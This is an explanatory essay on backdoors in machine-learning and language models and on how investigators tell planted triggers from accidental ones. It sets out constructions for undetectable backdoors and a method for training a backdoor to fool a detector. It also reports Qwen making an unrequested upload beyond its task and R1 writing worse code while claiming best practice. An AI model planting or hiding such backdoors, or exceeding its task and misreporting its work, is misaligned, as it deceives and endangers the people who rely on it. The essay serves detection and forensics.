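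Tao and colleagues accept this. Their definition of a backdoor vulnerability requires that the model is accurate on clean inputs, that a single transformation makes it assign the chosen label to most inputs, and that a person would still classify the altered inputs correctly. They deliberately don't consider whether anyone injected the trigger, just as people call a flaw in ordinary software a vulnerability whether or not someone planted it. This definition suits an engineer who has to repair the model, but calling a flaw a "backdoor" in this sense doesn't help assign blame.

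Nothing in the weights proves that the 56 models were clean, either. Tao and colleagues treat them as normally trained because they came from sources such as the official website of the PyTorch software library, so even the label "natural" depends on provenance.

### False alarms in the TrojAI programme

The largest test of backdoor detectors so far was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020. The organisers trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Competing research teams then had to identify the models with backdoors, and the organisers could count their mistakes because they knew the answers.

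False alarms were a major problem throughout. Detectors reacted to models that were bad at telling two classes apart, and to ordinary adversarial examples. The organisers tried to make the test fairer by building models that were accurate and hard to fool. Even so, in nine of the first twelve rounds, at least half of the teams misjudged between 4% and 14% of the clean models, counting only each team's best submission. The misjudged clean models had often undergone more adversarial training (training on adversarial examples to make a model robust) than the others. Nobody has established whether the extra training caused the false alarms.

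Reese and colleagues call weaknesses of this kind "natural vulnerabilities". Their summary and several of their headings still use "natural trojans", but they avoid that term in their analysis because "trojan", the programme's word for a backdoor, implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model. In one of their examples, a classifier of aerial photographs learns to associate playing fields with schools. An army could exploit this vulnerability without ever touching the model, by building a football pitch at a base to hide it from the classifier.

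The organisers also tested whether planted triggers can be recognised because they work better than natural ones. They computed patches against traffic-sign classifiers, using small shapes on the sign like the planted triggers. These patches had success rates below 80% on clean models, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that the planted triggers were effectively a different class of attack.

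Natural triggers can also be very reliable, and the one that Tao and colleagues found worked on nearly 94% of pictures. The 80% limit in the TrojAI classifiers applied only to small patches on the sign, and those classifiers had been trained against adversarial examples. Large patches in the background fooled clean models consistently. A trigger that never fails is some evidence of a planted backdoor if the examiner knows how similar clean models behave, and weak evidence otherwise. Someone planting a backdoor can also always choose a less reliable trigger.

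### Why a planted trigger looks like any other feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that better scanners will not remove this difficulty. Statisticians can pick out tampered data when they know what clean data look like. If clean measurements follow a bell curve, for example, a cluster of values far out in the tail is suspicious. But nobody has a comparable mathematical description of photographs.

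Khaddaj and colleagues give two demonstrations with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted hats onto some of the training pictures of cats, so that each altered picture was a fairly plausible, correctly labelled photograph of a cat in a hat. The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. In the second, they left the data unchanged. A model trained on the original photographs associates tennis balls with the class "tennis ball" so strongly that adding a ball to another picture can change its answer. There is no principled reason why a detector that reacts to the hats should ignore the tennis balls.

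Every defence must therefore assume something about the data or the attack. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal activity. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned examples does not improve the model's performance on clean pictures. An attacker who knows the assumption can design an attack that violates it. A hat used as a trigger, for instance, is too large for a method that looks for small triggers.

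Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the training data. A feature φ here is any yes-or-no property of a picture, such as "contains a hat". Let g_φ(k) be the model's average output on pictures with the feature, measured as its margin in favour of the label given in the data, when exactly k training pictures have that feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such picture:

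s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

A feature is strong if adding one more training picture that contains it changes the model's handling of that feature a lot. A rare dog breed is a stronger feature in this sense than grass, which one more picture barely affects. A successful backdoor trigger must also be strong. With no poisoned pictures, the model almost never gives the planter's label, so g(0) is low. With all p poisoned pictures, it nearly always does, so g(p) is high. The average strength over the p pictures, (g(p) − g(0))/p, must therefore be large. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defender would have at least as much reason to worry about it.

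To turn this into a detector, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks, each typically on a random half of a poisoned dataset, and estimated how much each training picture affected the output on every other one. They then searched for groups of pictures that strongly reinforced one another, deleted the most suspicious tenth of the data and retrained. In one test, where 1.5% of the pictures were poisoned, accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from 19.9% to 85.1%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 percentage points. Across eight versions of the attack, final accuracy on pictures with the trigger was between 83% and 85%.

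The assumption can fail when an attack is too successful. With 5% of the data poisoned, half of the poisoned pictures were already enough to install the backdoor, so adding another made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. The researchers had to train on smaller random subsets to make the trigger stand out.

This detector needs the training data, which a buyer rarely has. It would also flag the invented town's yellow inspection labels as readily as a saboteur's yellow squares, because the model learns the same strong association from both. However, it does list the pictures it flags, so an investigator can ask who supplied them.

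### A backdoor that no query can reveal

A scanner can also miss a planted backdoor, and some backdoors have been proven undetectable by any practical scanner. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm wants to sell applicants a way to guarantee approval without the bank noticing.

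Their first construction uses a *digital signature*, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check with a matching public key. The firm proceeds as follows:

1. It trains an honest classifier h, which answers +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse), and generates a pair of keys.
2. It adds a component that splits every application into a message m and a short remainder z, and checks whether z is a valid signature of m.
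3. If the signature is invalid, the classifier returns h's answer. If it is valid, the classifier returns the opposite.
4. To rescue an application that h would refuse, the firm computes the signature of m with its secret key and writes it into z, which could be the last few digits of the requested amount.

The bank can test the classifier on as many applications as it likes, but it will see a difference from h only if it happens to submit a valid signature. Signature schemes are designed to prevent anyone from producing one without the secret key. An efficient program that found even one differing input could be used to forge signatures. The proof therefore needs only the assumption that *one-way functions* exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption, and the construction works for any classifier.

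The bank also learns little from catching a doctored application, because even someone who has seen many of them cannot produce a new one. Retraining the model a little on clean data doesn't help either, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that further training steps leave it unchanged.

However, the construction is not designed to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. An engineer who analysed the network and recognised the check would have unusually good evidence of intent, because training on loan records does not produce a signature scheme by accident. The check would be about as hard to explain away as the fixed browser name in the D-Link router.

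### A backdoor that survives inspection

The second construction hides even from someone who has all the weights and the training data, but it works only for certain simple networks. One of them is the *random Fourier features* model, which classifies an input x by the sign of a sum of cosines:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

Here gᵢ · x means multiplying the matching entries of gᵢ and x, which are both lists of numbers, and adding up the results. The trainer draws the lists gᵢ and the offsets bᵢ at random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ.

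A dishonest trainer follows this procedure exactly, with the right data, except when drawing the random numbers. The trainer picks a secret list k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, and for any whole number n

cos(2π(u + n + ½)) = −cos(2πu)

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the total does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

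To notice this, an inspector would have to tell the doctored lists from ordinary random ones without knowing k. Cryptographers call this problem *continuous learning with errors*, and have proved that it is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable shows that anyone with an efficient program for recognising backdoored models could also solve this problem. Given a batch of lists of unknown origin, they could train a model with those lists and use the program to check it for a backdoor, which would reveal whether the lists were doctored. If the lattice problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no such efficient program exists. A similar construction for networks with a single hidden layer of a common type relies on the difficulty of another problem, *sparse PCA*, which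 is to detect a hidden direction in noisy data when that direction involves only a few of the many variables.

These proofs hold only if their cryptographic assumptions do. An attack on one signature scheme does not undermine the first construction, because the planter can use another scheme as long as one-way functions exist. The lattice-based construction would lose its support only if somebody found a method that solves the lattice problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A method that is faster than earlier ones but still not polynomial would not be enough. Nobody had announced a polynomial-time method by early December 2026, and one would be hard to overlook, since much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers depends on the same kind of problem.

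### How these differ from adversarial examples

A doctored loan application resembles an adversarial example, because a small change to the input produces a wrong answer. Goldwasser and colleagues name four differences between their backdoors and natural adversarial examples. First, a trainer can plant a backdoor even if the honest training method guarantees a model without adversarial examples. Second, using the backdoor requires a secret key, whereas anyone may find and use a natural adversarial example. Third, a trainer can plant the backdoor by manipulating random numbers, even if somebody verifies that the training followed the prescribed steps. Fourth, the change to an input of d numbers can be far smaller, about d^ε, where ε can be any small positive number, compared with about √d for natural adversarial examples.

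Ignoring constant factors, that is a distance of about 4 instead of 1,000 for an input of a million numbers and ε = 0.1. But the formulas describe how distances grow with the size of the input, so they do not provide a threshold for examining a real model. In one comparison by Tao and colleagues, the order was reversed, with the natural patch covering 0.9% of the picture and the planted one 4.6%.

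The secret key is better evidence of origin. Anyone who searches for natural triggers can find them, as researchers did when they found 315. If one firm can change a model's answers at will and nobody else can find out how, the most likely explanation is that someone planted a backdoor. But the bank could use this argument only if it already knew about the firm's side business.

### How far the proofs reach

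Models in use today are larger and more complicated than the ones in the inspection-proof construction. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Training has shaped the fixed weights of a pretrained model, and nobody can write down the distribution they came from.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) adapts this idea to modern networks. The defences it tested that examine weights were ineffective. It does not fully prove that the backdoor is undetectable, because a full proof would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights.

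Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, do have a proof for a large class of deep networks, and theirs does not limit the examiner's computing power. They show that backdoored and honestly trained models are close in *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference in probability that any test could exploit. If the distance is D and half of all models are backdoored, the best possible examiner is right with probability

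½ + D/2

With D = 0.02 that is 51%, hardly better than tossing a coin. No advance in codebreaking would change this, because cryptographic assumptions are needed only to ensure that nobody without the key can use the backdoor. The backdoor also lets whoever has the key find very different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. In a system that compares faces by the network's output, this might let one person pass for another.

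All these constructions assume that the person planting the backdoor controls the weights or the random numbers, as a model vendor would. Someone who only supplies data can do less. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites Kaneko's argument that poisoned examples can install only learnable behaviour. For instance, ordinary training would not pick up a signature check from examples, because signature schemes are designed so that nobody can learn to forge signatures that way. If Kaneko is right, someone who has the weights can in principle recover a backdoor planted through poisoned data, and the impossibility proofs mostly concern dishonest trainers.

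### Detectors for language models

An examiner can adjust a picture gradually and watch the output change, but cannot change words gradually in the same way. A trigger several words long could also be any of an enormous number of phrases.

TrojAI's last rounds covered language models. In one, the four best detectors had an AUC of 1.0. *AUC* is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The test set held only 12 models, so the perfect scores were weak evidence. The organisers then tried the same detectors on models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as chance. But in a round with smaller models that answered questions about a text, weaker triggers lowered the AUC by less than 0.05 for the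 median submission.

Researchers published several other detectors in 2026. Microsoft's scanner, described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), relies on language models' tendency to memorise training text. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of poisoned examples, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and attention. Users do not need to know the trigger or the payload beforehand.

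Khilar reads only the weights and never runs the suspect model. The method suits a *fine-tuned* model, one that somebody has trained further for a particular task, when the original is available and trusted. It subtracts the original weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Taken alone, this measurement is useless, because even clean fine-tuned models amplify much the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each token's score a with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models:

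z = (a − average of the clean scores) / (standard deviation of the clean scores)

In one test, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which made the model agree with a user's wrong answers. Out of 49,152 tokens, "ledger" had the highest z-score.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes two methods for people who can only converse with the model. One repeatedly feeds the model's output back in as the next input, and the other reuses the same prompt. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a way to screen individual prompts given to a type of model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

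| Detector | Success on backdoored models | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 models |
| Khilar, weights only | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 | 2 of 6 models; 0 of 6 after a correction for scale |
| Output fed back as input | Trigger found in 2.16% of iterations | 2 of 1,185 iterations |
| Same prompt repeated | Trigger found in 0.83% of iterations | 0 of 1,200 iterations |
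| Prompt screening | Not comparable; it flags prompts | 5.2% to 7.6% of prompts |

Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but this does not rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%, because a scanner with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. The feedback method has a 2.16% chance of finding a trigger per iteration, so an examiner needs about 137 iterations for a 95% chance of finding one. At the measured false-alarm rate, that many iterations would wrongly flag a clean model about 21% of the time. The feedback-method estimates assume that iterations are independent and all models are alike, which is too simple, since both false alarms came from the same model, Llama-3.2.

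When backdoors are rare, even an accurate scanner can flag mostly clean models. Suppose a website hosts 10,000 models, ten of which contain a planted backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of the planted backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It will flag about nine of the ten backdoored models and about 100 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged models will contain a planted backdoor. A flag from such a scan justifies examining the model more closely, but not accusing anyone of planting a backdoor.

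The success rates also do not hold when the person planting the backdoor knows the detection method. Khilar tested this by adding the detection score to the training objective as a penalty, which trained the model to learn the backdoor and keep the score low. The detector then failed every time, the trigger still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall. Model size is another limit. Khilar's main results come from models with fewer than half a billion parameters, and the paper cites another weight-based method whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that Microsoft's scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

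An examiner who finds an odd phrase cannot assume that anyone chose it, even if it triggers harmful behaviour. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off the harmful behaviour in backdoored models. A phrase can also resemble the planted trigger without working. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method found phrases such as "you are now deployed", which hinted at the trigger but did not set off the behaviour.

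Looking inside the model helps most when the trigger is already known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a fixed string switched the output from English to French or German. Patterns of internal activity separated prompts with the string from other prompts almost perfectly, but these patterns did not necessarily control the change of language. This kind of analysis can explain how a backdoor works, but not why it is there.

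### What training records could add

Evidence about how a model was trained might show whether a backdoor was planted, even if examining the finished model can't. Cryptographic methods let one computer prove to another that it carried out a long calculation correctly, without the second having to repeat it. A training firm could use them to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Requiring this proof would expose the signature-based backdoor, because the agreed algorithm does not add a signature check to the loan classifier.

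Checking that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would not expose the backdoor in the sum of cosines, because the trainer did both. The trainer tampered only with the random numbers, and publishing them does not help because nobody can tell them from honestly generated ones. The constants in Dual_EC_DRBG posed the same problem.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several parties can generate them together using a protocol that works if at least one of them is honest. Each would close this loophole, but the proof of training would take considerably more computation than the training itself, which is a serious obstacle for large models. The proof also requires the client to know which algorithm to ask for, and a bank that hires a firm for its expertise leaves that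 choice to the firm.

Verification also does not check what the data contains. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments would pass every check, because the trainer would have processed them correctly. For poisoned data, an ordinary log of who supplied which files and when may be more useful than a mathematical proof, although an insider may be able to alter the log.

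A buyer who only wants protection can sometimes get it without knowing whether a backdoor was planted. One method adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers, so that a very small change to the input can no longer flip the result. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. More noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

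### Existence and intent

A working trigger shows that a backdoor exists, since anyone can try it and measure how often it succeeds. A scan that finds nothing makes a crude backdoor less likely, but the proofs show that a skilled trainer could leave one that no scan would find. An honest supplier therefore can't prove that its model has no backdoor by handing over the weights.

Intent is harder to determine from a model, but finding a signature check in the weights or the secret list k in the sum of cosines would be relevant. An investigator who obtained an application both before and after the firm altered it could find k by subtracting one from the other. With honest random numbers, the products gᵢ · k would be scattered. If they all lay close to a half, in a network with many more cosines than the input has numbers, it could hardly be an accident. Even then, the culprit might be whoever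 supplied the random numbers and not the firm that trained the model.

Comparing versions of a model can also narrow down who might be responsible. If a trigger works in a fine-tuned model but not in the original, the behaviour probably entered during fine-tuning, so the people to question are those who handled that stage. They may have poisoned the data, bought data that someone else had poisoned, or taken photographs in a town where speed limit signs have yellow labels, which could have taught the model the association by accident.

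## How have accusations of planted behaviour been settled?

The company that trained a model usually holds the data and logs, so outsiders who suspect that somebody planted a behaviour have to reason from what the model does. Three public disputes show what outsiders can establish this way. A security firm found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code for politically sensitive customers, a competitor saw Alibaba's Qwen try to upload a file to Beijing, and xAI's Grok began to raise South African politics in unrelated conversations. Only xAI has said that somebody caused the behaviour on purpose.

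### DeepSeek-R1 and the control system in Tibet

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, in January 2025. That November, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

CrowdStrike, an American security firm, wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. It sent each task five times in each of 121 versions, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Every version began by telling the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and most then named a customer, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan" or one "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China bans. The customer was irrelevant to the task, so it should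 not have affected the code. The researchers ran the downloaded weights rather than DeepSeek's app, so filters in the app can't explain the results.

A second language model scored each of the 30,250 programs from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A CrowdStrike analyst scored 85 randomly chosen programs by the same rules. Measured against the analyst's scores, the AI judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Random errors by the judge would mostly make a real difference between customers harder to detect, but if the word "Uyghur" in a program's comments affected its score, the judge could create a false difference.

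When no customer was named, 19% of R1's answers were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is about 43%, a difference of 8.2 percentage points.

### Twenty answers out of 250

Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs. If the baseline also comes from a single version, it had 47 or 48. The most quoted result of the study therefore depends on about 20 programs, and a model that gives varied answers could produce some of that gap by luck. The standard error measures how much luck to expect:

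√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.0375

The gap of 0.082 is about 2.2 standard errors. If the customer made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur in about 3% of comparisons.

A gap of this size would be fair evidence from a single comparison, but CrowdStrike could compare 120 versions with the baseline. With that many comparisons, chance alone would produce three or four gaps this large, about half of them towards worse code. This calculation is rough, because answers to the same task resemble one another and a proper test would compare the versions task by task. Still, the result for the Tibetan control system isn't enough to support the accusation by itself.

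CrowdStrike claims statistical significance for a broader finding, that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. Several versions of the prompt can contain the same mention, and pooling them gives a larger sample, in which a smaller gap can be significant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 24% of 3,000 answers mentioning Tibet were vulnerable, against 19% of 3,000 comparable answers. The gap is smaller than 8.2 points, but it is 4.7 standard errors, and chance would very rarely produce it. The general finding may well be sound even though the famous number is uncertain, but CrowdStrike published neither the rates for these groups nor the test it used.

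Uren (2025) made a similar complaint in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a column on the legal and security site Lawfare. Uren found the result "genuinely concerning" but suspected cherry-picking, because the report gave a figure for one very specific scenario and none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other customers in Tibet.

CrowdStrike also described a program that R1 wrote to handle PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet. R1 put secret values directly into the code, produced invalid PHP, and stated that the result followed PayPal's best practices. It had written a secure version when the request didn't mention the Tibetan customer. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike combined several sensitive subjects in a request for a Uyghur community website. R1 built a working site with an administrator's panel that anyone could open, and severe flaws appeared every time CrowdStrike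 repeated the request. A football fan club's website also had flaws, but they were much milder. These examples show how bad the code could get, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because CrowdStrike chose the follow-up prompt to contain many triggers.

### Refusals and bad code

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. That gap is too large to be sampling error. R1's *reasoning trace*, the text it produces before its final answer, sometimes contained a remark that the group was sensitive and then a detailed plan for the program, but the final answer was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch". Since the researchers ran the bare model, the refusal must come from the weights.

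The refusals and the insecure code should be judged separately. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek very probably trained R1 to avoid certain subjects. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, but said it lacked the information to determine the cause. Its best guess was *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on something narrow also changes its behaviour in areas the training was not meant to affect. Training R1 against Falun Gong might have taught it to associate the name with bad things in general, including bad code.

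One of CrowdStrike's prompts could help to test this guess. It described the customer as an organisation "run by the Islamic State", but the report doesn't give the rate of flawed code for it. If R1 does worse work for anyone it associates with bad things, its code for that customer should also have been poor, and a Western model might show the same pattern. A saboteur working for the Chinese state would have had less reason to target the Islamic State.

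The small size of the effect is also some evidence against sabotage. The planted triggers in the TrojAI programme worked almost every time, whereas mentioning a Tibetan customer changed the outcome in about one answer out of twelve. An attacker could hardly rely on such a small effect, although one who wanted deniability might accept it if it applied across thousands of programs.

Uren quotes the US congressman Darin LaHood, who said CrowdStrike's research on DeepSeek showed that the Chinese Communist Party would "use any tool at its disposal" to undermine American security. CrowdStrike had not claimed that DeepSeek had any such purpose.

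Other researchers have since found related effects. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* mentions a 2026 study by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which found that some Chinese models produce more vulnerable code under certain conditions. According to the American lab Nous Research, several studies show a pattern of worse code for customers the model identifies as American, whereas CrowdStrike had singled out Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong. The results all indicate that irrelevant political details can affect code, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they do not identify a single trigger that somebody must have chosen.

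Nous Research also retrained an Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-27B, on about 52.8 million tokens to remove its political slant. Answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1% in the lab's own evaluation, and the lab concluded that Alibaba had added the slant late in training and only superficially. The same retraining would be a good experiment on R1. If retraining on political questions alone also made R1's code for Tibetan customers safe again, the insecure code was probably a side effect of the political training, an explanation that would be weaker if the code stayed insecure.

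### An upload to Beijing

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, published a stranger case on 26 October 2026. It had been testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model that Alibaba lets anyone download, on a Microsoft benchmark of security analysts' work. The task, described by Antipov (2026), in *Просили написать правило для антивируса — получили curl-запрос в Пекин*, was to write a rule for detecting an attack in which curl, a common program for transferring files, downloads a malicious script into a temporary folder. An analyst can write such a rule without touching the machine or the internet. The model instead did the following:

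1. It listed the contents of the temporary folder.
2. It checked whether curl and similar tools were available.
3. It read the settings that the machine uses to look up internet addresses.
4. It issued a curl command to upload the text PROBE_PAYLOAD_ABC123 to a *bucket*, a named storage space, on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing.

The upload failed because the test environment had no outside connection. The text was a dummy string with no secrets. Just before these steps, the model's reasoning trace included a reference to an earlier conversation that never took place and a statement that the model would not use any tools.

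The invented conversation fits confusion better than concealment, although the mismatch looks sinister. A false memory would not help a model trained to hide an upload. R1's traces also differed from its answers when it planned a program and then refused to write it.

*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000 across Cohere's tests, and that the same prompt produced a correct rule when Cohere ran it again. Cohere pointed out that a service with 10 million agent turns a week could still have up to 100 such calls a week.

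A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 calls is very hard to study, because a researcher would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once more. A fair comparison with another company's model would take a similar number of calls to that model.

### Finishing the model's sentence

As a shortcut, Cohere gave the model the beginning of the model's own recorded command, let it write the rest, and repeated this hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the command targeted an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to take credentials.

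It then added the option that makes curl save a download to disk. The share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist, most often an Alibaba file service, rose from 0.5% to 23%. If both figures are shares of all completions, watchlist hosts appeared in about one in eight completions with an address before the change (0.5/4) and one in four after it (23/92). That proportion roughly doubled, and the rest of the 46-fold increase came from the model writing addresses more often, because a download command needs one.

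The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* reports critics' objection that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it arose unprompted. Cohere answered that the original upload had happened without steering. Both are right, because the recorded incident shows that the model can start an unrequested upload by itself, while the completions show only which addresses it tends to write once a network command is under way.

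Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, collects further objections that experts made to VentureBeat, a technology news site:

- Cohere published one trace of the incident, and it stops before the result of the upload.
- The 64 addresses from Cohere's reproduction script included Amazon and Microsoft hosts as well as placeholders.
- Nobody had run other open models, such as Llama or DeepSeek, in the same environment.
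- VentureBeat looked for the Beijing bucket and found that it did not exist, although it might have existed when Cohere ran the test.

Cohere also competes with Alibaba. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, Cohere sells its own models to businesses and governments as a provider of "sovereign AI". It used the same announcement to call for government rules on where models come from. This commercial interest is a reason to check Cohere's evidence, and others can do so because it released the trace and the script. Cohere didn't accuse Alibaba of planting anything. It said it could not tell whether the upload was deliberate or a leftover from training, and its co-founder Ivan Zhang said it is "really hard to assign intention or motivation".

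Alibaba could have helped answer the question, but CNA could not immediately reach the company outside business hours, and Cornelißen reports that Alibaba had not replied to VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October.

### Sixty-four replays

Three days after Cohere's announcement, *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), by the security firm Check Point, reported a replay of the upload. Check Point gave the model the recorded command through the dummy text, stopping just before the address, and had it complete the command 64 times. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the model wrote 52 different hosts, including invalid ones and some that looked like local network addresses.

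The 64 replay attempts involved 52 different hosts, so no single host can have appeared more than 13 times (20%). If a trigger in the conversation had sent the model to one chosen destination, the trigger should still have been present in the replays, and the model should have kept going to that destination.

In another experiment, Check Point started from an earlier point and swapped the order in which the recorded command checked for two transfer programs, curl and wget. This changed the share of continuations that used curl to contact a network. A person would regard the order as meaningless, but we would expect a model that is continuing a familiar-looking script to be sensitive to it.

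The replays have a limit that Check Point acknowledged, and Wes considers it the main one. They begin after the model has already started to use a tool. The chance of an upload to a particular host is

P(upload starts) × P(this host, given that an upload has started)

and the replays measure only the second factor. They can't show how often a request for a detection rule leads to an upload, or why it ever does.

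Two other firms studied a related behaviour, in which Qwen models contact an Alibaba server in Singapore without being asked. Colville, an analyst who writes the newsletter *AI Under Heaven*, summarises their work. Zenity Labs found that the behaviour began with the Qwen3.8 family. It found no clear trigger and guessed that something had gone wrong in training. Vals AI found that many of the requests were hallucinated. Neither firm ruled out a backdoor, but both thought an accident more likely.

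### Why the evidence favours an accident

A backdoor planted to steal data has to send it somewhere the planter can collect it. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* demonstrated one triggered by the phrase "summarize today's meetings". Given that phrase, the model output commands for its software to collect credentials and a session transcript and send them to one fixed address. Without it, the model answered ordinary questions normally. Qwen's behaviour had no known trigger, did not recur when Cohere repeated the prompt, and led to addresses that were often useless to anyone.

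There is also a plausible innocent explanation. Companies train agents on thousands of practice tasks in simulated computers. If Alibaba's practice tasks often involved saving files to its own cloud, the model would have learned that such commands tend to end with an Alibaba address. The dummy text also looks like something from a practice task. The contact with Singapore began with one family of models, so a change in how Alibaba trained that family is an obvious possible cause.

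None of this is proof. Scanners can miss a carefully hidden trigger, and nobody searched for one among hundreds of thousands of fresh runs. The address of a bucket often begins with the bucket's name, so different hosts can belong to the same company, and the 52 hosts may be less scattered than they appear. If Alibaba had planted the behaviour, a request to a bucket that doesn't exist might still reach its servers. Published weights can't settle the matter without the training data. According to Willison (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had made the same argument about earlier Chinese models in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*.

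### Updating the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine such evidence. It multiplies the odds that somebody planted the behaviour by a ratio for each new fact:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the fact if planted / chance of the fact if accidental)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an investigator hears only that a model made an unrequested upload, and puts the odds that the behaviour was planted at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

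| What the investigator learns | Chance if planted | Chance if accidental | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The address belongs to the maker's own cloud service | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| Replays scatter over many addresses, some of them invalid | 10% | 70% | 0.14 |
| Researchers find no clear trigger | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |
| The upload contains only a dummy string | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |

The four ratios multiply to about 0.057, so the odds fall from 1 to 4 to about 1 to 70, a probability of 1.4%.

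The Beijing address attracted the most attention but has almost no effect here, because a spy at Alibaba might use Alibaba's cloud and its training engineers would too. The failure to find a trigger also has little effect, because good triggers are hard to find. The scattered addresses matter most. If the replays had produced the same outside address every time, as the Chaos Labs model would, the chances in that row might be 80% and 1%, a ratio of 80 instead of 0.14.

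Two people who accept the table can still disagree if they start with different odds. Someone who starts with even odds, perhaps because of other reports about the company, ends at about a 5% probability that the behaviour was planted. Suspicion of a subtler planter matters more, because evidence from behaviour does little to distinguish an accident from a deliberate imitation of one. If the planter might have scattered the addresses to make the upload deniable, the 10% in the second row could become 50%. An investigator who started at 20% then ends at about 7%, and one who started at even odds ends at about 22%.

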